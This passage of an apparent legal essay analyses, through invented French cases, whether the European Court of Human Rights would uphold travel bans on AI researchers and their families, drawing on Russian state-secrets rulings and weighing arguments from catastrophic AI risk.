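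The family rule is also hard to explain as a way to protect secrets, since a child is unlikely to know how her father's company trains its models. It makes more sense as a way to ensure that executives return, because someone whose family must stay behind is less likely to defect. That may make the rule effective, but it comes close to using relatives as security for the executive's return.

For ordinary trips, the limits seem to protect as little as Russia's ban did. Chinese companies already reveal a good deal by publishing the weights of many of their models. Researchers who stay at home also miss conferences and visits to other laboratories, where they might have learned as much as they revealed.

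Governments can also restrict the work people do abroad instead of their travel. In October 2022, the United States began requiring its citizens and permanent residents to get a licence before helping to develop or produce certain advanced chips in China. An American chip engineer can still take a holiday in Shanghai without the US government's permission, but she risks prosecution if she helps make those chips there without a licence.

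Another problem with China's approval system, which a better design could avoid, is that its criteria are not public. A company therefore cannot tell a new employee whether she will need approval, for how long, or whether the requirement will continue after she resigns. The Russian applicants could at least read the law, and they usually knew when their ban would end.

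## Four AI researchers put to the Court's test

The Court does not appear to have ruled on a travel restriction for an AI researcher, so predictions have to be inferred from its cases about rocket designers, debtors and terrorism suspects. The four invented cases below show how much can be inferred. All are set in France, which has ratified Protocol No. 4. In each case, a published law sets out whom the restriction covers, who decides and when it ends, if it does, so France has a reasonable legal basis. The confidence ratings are rough judgements.

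| Who | Likely result | Confidence | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former employee under a five-year ban who wants to visit a sick parent | Violation | High | Whether a private visit makes disclosure more likely |
| Current employee who needs approval for every trip | Open | Low | Whether officials refuse trips only on specific evidence |
| That employee's children | Violation | Fairly high | Whether a family tie can justify a restriction |
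| Former employee hired by a secret project abroad | Probably no violation | Low | Whether the project endangers people in France |
| Everyone with the know-how, with no end date | Violation | Fairly high | Whether France can justify a ban without looking at individuals |

### A sick parent and a five-year ban

A researcher left an AI laboratory 18 months ago and lost access to its training methods at the same time. She may not leave France for any private reason until five years after that date. Her mother in São Paulo has fallen ill, and she asks to visit for two weeks. The ministry refuses because of her former job.

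This is very close to Mr Bartik's case. The Court would probably accept national security as the ban's aim, provided the government did not rely on the commercial value of the methods. But the ban is no more connected to that aim than Russia's was, because the researcher can describe a training method to a foreign company in an encrypted message without leaving the country. The Court's argument is stronger now than it was in 1997, when Mr Bartik applied for his passport and would have had to telephone or write a letter.

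France could reply that AI know-how is partly a skill, but she could not teach much of it during two weeks at her mother's bedside. France could also argue that her knowledge is fresh, but Mr Soltysyak won his case even though his knowledge was fresher.

A more serious worry is that she might take a job in Brazil and not come back. A ban would prevent that, but nobody has concrete evidence that she plans to do it. The ministry looked only at her former job, so it would have refused a colleague with a signed Brazilian contract in the same words.

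The remaining parts of the test also favour her. She has three and a half years of the ban left, and her mother may not live that long. Officials would have to take particular care over her request, as they should have done with Mr Boldyrev's.

France could let her go after all, but the Court might still find the ban unjustified. According to the European Court of Human Rights' guide on Article 2 of Protocol No. 4, permission to travel counts heavily in a state's favour if the restriction is reasonably short and has a real link to its purpose. Permission is not decisive if the Court seriously doubts that the restriction is justified. A compassionate exception would let the researcher go to São Paulo, which matters most to her, but she could still challenge the ban over her next trip.

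### Permission for every trip

Another researcher still works at a French laboratory and has access to unreleased training methods. She and her children, who are 12 and 19, need official approval each time they go abroad. China reportedly applies a similar rule to some AI executives and their families.

Having to ask for permission already limits her right to leave. France would again have little difficulty showing a legitimate aim. It also avoids the inconsistency that the European Court of Human Rights criticised in *Berkovich*, because it restricts her while her knowledge is current. But requiring approval for a trip to Lisbon doesn't stop her from emailing a secret from her desk.

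Approval still has an advantage over a ban, because officials look at each trip. They might notice that her conference invitation comes from a front company for a foreign intelligence service, or tell her to leave her work laptop at home because foreign border officers could copy it. However, a duty to report trips would give officials the same chance to warn her, and a rule against taking work devices abroad would protect the laptop, without requiring permission to travel.

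Much would therefore depend on how officials used their power to refuse. In *Makedonski v. Bulgaria* (2011), the authorities took about six months to answer a travel request from a man facing criminal proceedings, which the Court found unreasonable, according to its guide. Repeated refusals in stock phrases also suggest that a restriction is disproportionate. If the researcher asks in January to attend a wedding in March and France approves the trip only in June, the delay has the same effect as a refusal.

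Suppose instead that the requirement ends when she leaves the job, and that officials answer within a week, refuse only when they have specific evidence about the trip, and give reasons that a court can review. The burden would be small, and the common European standard is much less certain for serving staff than for people who have left. France might well win, but its odds are not much better than even, because a duty to report would achieve most of what the requirement does.

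The children have a much better case than their mother. Protocol No. 4 protects "everyone", so each child has a separate right to leave, and neither knows anything about training AI models. The rule may well make their mother more likely to come home, but France would be restricting the children to control her.

The nearest precedent is *Labita v. Italy* (2000), in which the Italian authorities had placed a man under special police supervision as a suspected Mafia member. His late brother-in-law had been a Mafia boss. According to the European Court of Human Rights' guide, that tie was not enough without concrete evidence that he might commit an offence himself. Nobody suspects the researcher's children of anything. The Court has accepted limits on children's travel, but these were meant to protect the children and their parents, for example where one parent might abduct a child.

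The children would probably win even if their mother lost. France's best argument is that a foreign intelligence service could threaten the 19-year-old at university in Boston to put pressure on her mother. This could happen, but without evidence of such a threat, it is the kind of claim that the European Court of Human Rights called "mere conjecture" in *Soltysyak*. The state could also warn the daughter and let her decide.

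### A job with a secret project abroad

Many states have now agreed to ban the development of frontier AI. A former employee of a French laboratory has accepted a job with a secret project in a state that refused to join. French intelligence officers have his signed contract and messages about his start date. After hearing him and his lawyer, a judge forbids him to travel to that state for one year.

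France wants to stop him from helping to build a dangerous system, which is a different aim from keeping secrets. Two other people show the difference:

- A secretary once copied a file of training methods that she does not understand. She could disclose it, but no project would hire her to build models.
- A gifted researcher learned everything he knows from published papers. He has no secrets to disclose, but he could speed up the project a good deal.

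A restriction meant to prevent disclosure would cover the secretary but not the researcher. If it were meant to prevent dangerous work, it would cover only the researcher. The European Court of Human Rights considered only disclosure in *Bartik*, so that ruling does not settle this case.

Protocol No. 4 has a closed list of permitted aims that does not mention dangerous work, so France would have to rely on national security, public safety or the prevention of crime. That should not be difficult, because according to the Court's guide these aims are broad and the Court has rarely doubted a government's stated aim. If France made it a crime to join such a project, it could also cite cases in which the Court accepted serious restrictions on suspected members of criminal groups before any conviction. But making conduct a crime does not prove that it is dangerous, just as Russia's later decision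 to criminalise breaking its travel ban does not justify the ban.

A harder question is whether France may restrict someone because of a danger that arises abroad. In *Stamose v. Bulgaria* (2012), Bulgaria had banned a Bulgarian from all foreign travel for two years after the United States deported him for breaking its immigration rules. The ban was partly meant to keep other states from tightening their visa rules for Bulgarians. According to the Court's guide, the judges did not decide whether this aim was legitimate. They called the ban "draconian" and noted that his offence had not directly affected Bulgaria. They also held that international pressure alone could not justify a restriction imposed without regard to his circumstances.

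So France could not defend the order just by citing its duties under the international agreement. It would have to show that a system built by the project might harm people in France. Many AI researchers believe that such a system could escape human control or help attackers anywhere in the world, which would put people in France at risk. Others disagree, and the Court would have to decide how far to trust the government's experts. If France's real concern was that the other state might overtake French companies, that aim would not be on the list.

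*Mørck Jensen v. Denmark*, which concerned travel to conflict zones, is a better precedent for France than any of the Russian cases. The European Court of Human Rights's guide lists the general threat that such journeys pose to society as a relevant factor. A state may therefore sometimes limit travel because of the danger associated with a particular place, regardless of what secrets the traveller knows. But the war in Syria was public knowledge, whereas France would have to prove that the secret project existed and was dangerous.

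The order also has a real link to its aim. The man could do some of the work from Paris, but a secret project has good reason to keep its staff on site, because a remote connection could expose it. Prosecuting him later would achieve little if the other state refused to send him back. He could fly to a third country and travel on from there, so the order would need a penalty that deterred him. Taking his passport would be more effective, but it would stop him from going almost anywhere else, which the judge did not order.

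The evidence concerns the AI researcher's own plans, and Russia never had evidence of that kind. France must have it when the judge orders the travel ban. In *Baumann v. France* (2001), the authorities seized a man's passport during an investigation into other people, and police abroad later arrested him in an unrelated case. According to its own guide, the Court did not let France use that arrest to justify keeping the passport. If officers found the researcher's contract only after six months, the contract could not justify the ban during those months.

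His opinions would not be enough either. Publicly calling the AI ban foolish does not show that a researcher will join a secret project.

One year is short compared with Russia's five, but *Baumann* also established that even a brief restriction needs a legitimate aim. The judge should review the order every month or two, because the project might withdraw its offer in the spring. A second year would need fresh evidence. The delay must also be useful, which it would be if inspectors or diplomats could use the year to stop the project. Otherwise, the man may simply start work a year late.

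The burden is fairly light, since he can go on holiday or take a job almost anywhere else. It would be much heavier if his sister lived in the forbidden state, so the order should let him ask for permission to visit her, as Danish law would have done.

France would probably win this case. The careful hearing would help, because the Court can give a state more discretion when its national courts have reviewed the case well, as it did in *Mørck Jensen*. Confidence in this prediction should be low, because the Court has never considered a danger quite like this one and might not accept the government's account of it.

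### Everyone with the know-how, with no end date

In the last case, governments have confined all frontier AI work to one international project. Everyone who knows how to build the most advanced models may travel among the member states but may not leave them, and the ban has no end date. A French researcher who left the field six years ago wants to go trekking in Nepal, which is not a member state.

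France cannot avoid responsibility by citing the treaty. The Court found a violation when Switzerland kept Mr Nada from crossing its territory, even though Switzerland was applying United Nations sanctions. But France has a serious aim, the same one as in the secret project case. If the member states also control the supply of AI chips, an outside project may need experienced people more than anything else, so keeping them inside the member states would make such a project harder to start.

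The ban nevertheless treats the trekker the same as someone with a contract at an outside project. It also does not stop anyone from helping such a project by message. Member states could try to prevent that by reading the messages of everyone with the know-how. This would make the ban more effective, but France would then have to justify mass surveillance as well as confinement.

The missing end date is another serious weakness, because a restriction must stay justified for as long as it lasts. According to the European Court of Human Rights's guide, the need for a restriction inevitably diminishes with time. That might be wrong here, because know-how could stay valuable for years if nobody was allowed to improve on it. Even then, officials would have to check whether this person, who has not trained a model for six years, still has valuable know-how.

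In *Timofeyev and Postupkin v. Russia* (2021), the Court accepted that a man could not challenge his surveillance during its first three years. But he was a dangerous repeat offender, and he had to report to the police only once a month. The trekker has committed no crime and faces a much heavier restriction.

The ban is heavier the fewer states have joined. If 150 have, it only rules out certain destinations and leaves most of the world open, but if only six have, it confines people to a small part of the world. In *Streletz, Kessler and Krenz v. Germany* (2001), former East German leaders argued that their border regime had been necessary for national security. According to the Court's guide, the Court replied that stopping almost a whole population from leaving could not be necessary for that purpose. A ban that lets AI experts visit every member state is far less extreme, but it resembles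 East Germany's regime in restricting people however harmless their plans are.

France could not avoid the strict test by arguing that the ban serves the public interest. Protocol No. 4's separate "public interest" test applies only to restrictions on movement and residence in particular areas within a country. It might apply to a rule that project staff must live near the laboratory, but it does not apply to a ban on leaving France.

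To win, France would need to explain why it could not assess people one by one. It might argue that a single undetected departure could cause irreversible harm, and that nobody can tell in advance who will leave. The Court has occasionally accepted a general rule without individual exceptions. In *Animal Defenders International v. the United Kingdom* (2013), it upheld a ban on paid political advertising on television and radio by nine votes to eight, partly because Parliament and the British courts had examined the rule thoroughly.

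France would need an equally careful record, showing why controls on chips and inspections of data centres were not enough, how many people the ban had to cover and why covering fewer would not work. Even then, the precedent would help France only a little, because the campaigners in the British case could still use newspapers and the internet, while the trekker has no other way of getting to Nepal.

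A narrower rule would have a better chance before the Court. It could cover only people with rare and current skills, require a review of each case every six months, and allow family visits and holidays unless there was evidence of a planned move. It should also treat people who joined the project on negotiated terms differently from those who learned the same methods years earlier and never agreed to any terms. Such a rule would not be a blanket ban, and the Court could judge it largely by how officials applied it to each person.

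### Does the scale of the risk lower the bar?

Someone who believes advanced AI could kill millions of people, or everyone, may find this concern about family visits absurd. Suppose that barring 5,000 researchers from travelling reduces the chance of a disaster that would kill a billion people by one in a million. The ban would then save 1,000 lives on average (1,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000), and most people would give up many holidays to save that many lives.

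This is a good argument about how to weigh a ban that works, and the Court's approach allows for it. The Court's guide lists the nature and severity of the risk among the relevant factors, and the Court has accepted severe restrictions on people the authorities suspected of planning terrorism. A very large danger could also justify acting before officials had collected all the evidence, or acting on a smaller chance that a particular person would cause harm.

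But the argument depends entirely on the one-in-a-million figure. If the ban does not reduce the chance of disaster, it saves nobody, however terrible the disaster would be. Russia made a similar mistake when it stressed how important its secrets were without showing that its travel ban protected them.

It is also hard to know whether such a small supposed benefit is a benefit at all. The same ban might push talented researchers to leave before it covered them, or stop safety experts from warning foreign colleagues about a dangerous method. If those effects raised the chance of disaster by two in a million, the ban would cause 1,000 deaths on average. Nobody can measure such tiny changes, so a government could use the calculation to defend almost any restriction, including house arrest for every AI researcher.

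France could show that a secret project exists, that it needs experienced people and that this man has agreed to join it. Intelligence services routinely investigate facts like these. The Court would not have to ask for evidence of a disaster, which a government might object it cannot have because no such disaster has ever happened.

If the danger were immediate, France could use Article 15 to suspend the right to leave. It might still be able to do so if an AI emergency lasted for years, because the Court noted in *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009) that its case-law had never expressly required an emergency to be temporary. But a ban on visiting a sick mother would still need a strong link to the emergency, and France would have the same trouble showing one as it has under the ordinary test.

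The scale of AI risk therefore helps France most against the man with the contract, because the order against him has a real connection to the danger. It helps somewhat in the case of the international project and hardly at all in the case of the sick parent.

### Are three rulings against Russia enough?

All three state-secrets rulings concern one country, which kept an old Soviet rule it had promised to repeal. Seven-judge panels decided them, so the Court's seventeen-judge Grand Chamber could take a different view. The rulings also do not formally bind France, since a state must carry out only the judgments in its own cases. They may therefore be a weak guide to how the Court would treat a French AI researcher.

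According to the European Court of Human Rights's guide, the Court's judgments explain and develop the Convention's rules as well as deciding individual cases, and the Court applies principles from one kind of travel restriction to another where they are relevant.

France would have little chance of persuading the Court that the requirement to examine each person's case applies only to Russia. The guide cites 19 judgments in which the Court found a violation because officials had applied an automatic restriction without examining the person's circumstances. The judgments concern eight countries, and 15 of them are against countries other than Russia, including Italy, Poland and Hungary. Many of the 19 involve debts or criminal proceedings.

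The finding that a travel ban does not protect secrets has a narrower basis, because the guide cites only the three Russian cases for it. But the reasoning also applies to France, since people in Paris can send messages abroad at least as easily as people in Moscow. France also could not claim that its ban had ever worked alongside censorship, as the Soviet ban might have.

The result does not carry over so easily. The Committee of Ministers summarised *Bartik* and *Soltysyak* as cases in which Russia had refused travel on the "sole ground" of past access to classified information. That description fits the researcher with the sick mother very well, but not the man with the contract, whom the judge restricted because of what he was about to do. A French court would find the Danish ruling on conflict zones more useful in his case than all three judgments against Russia.
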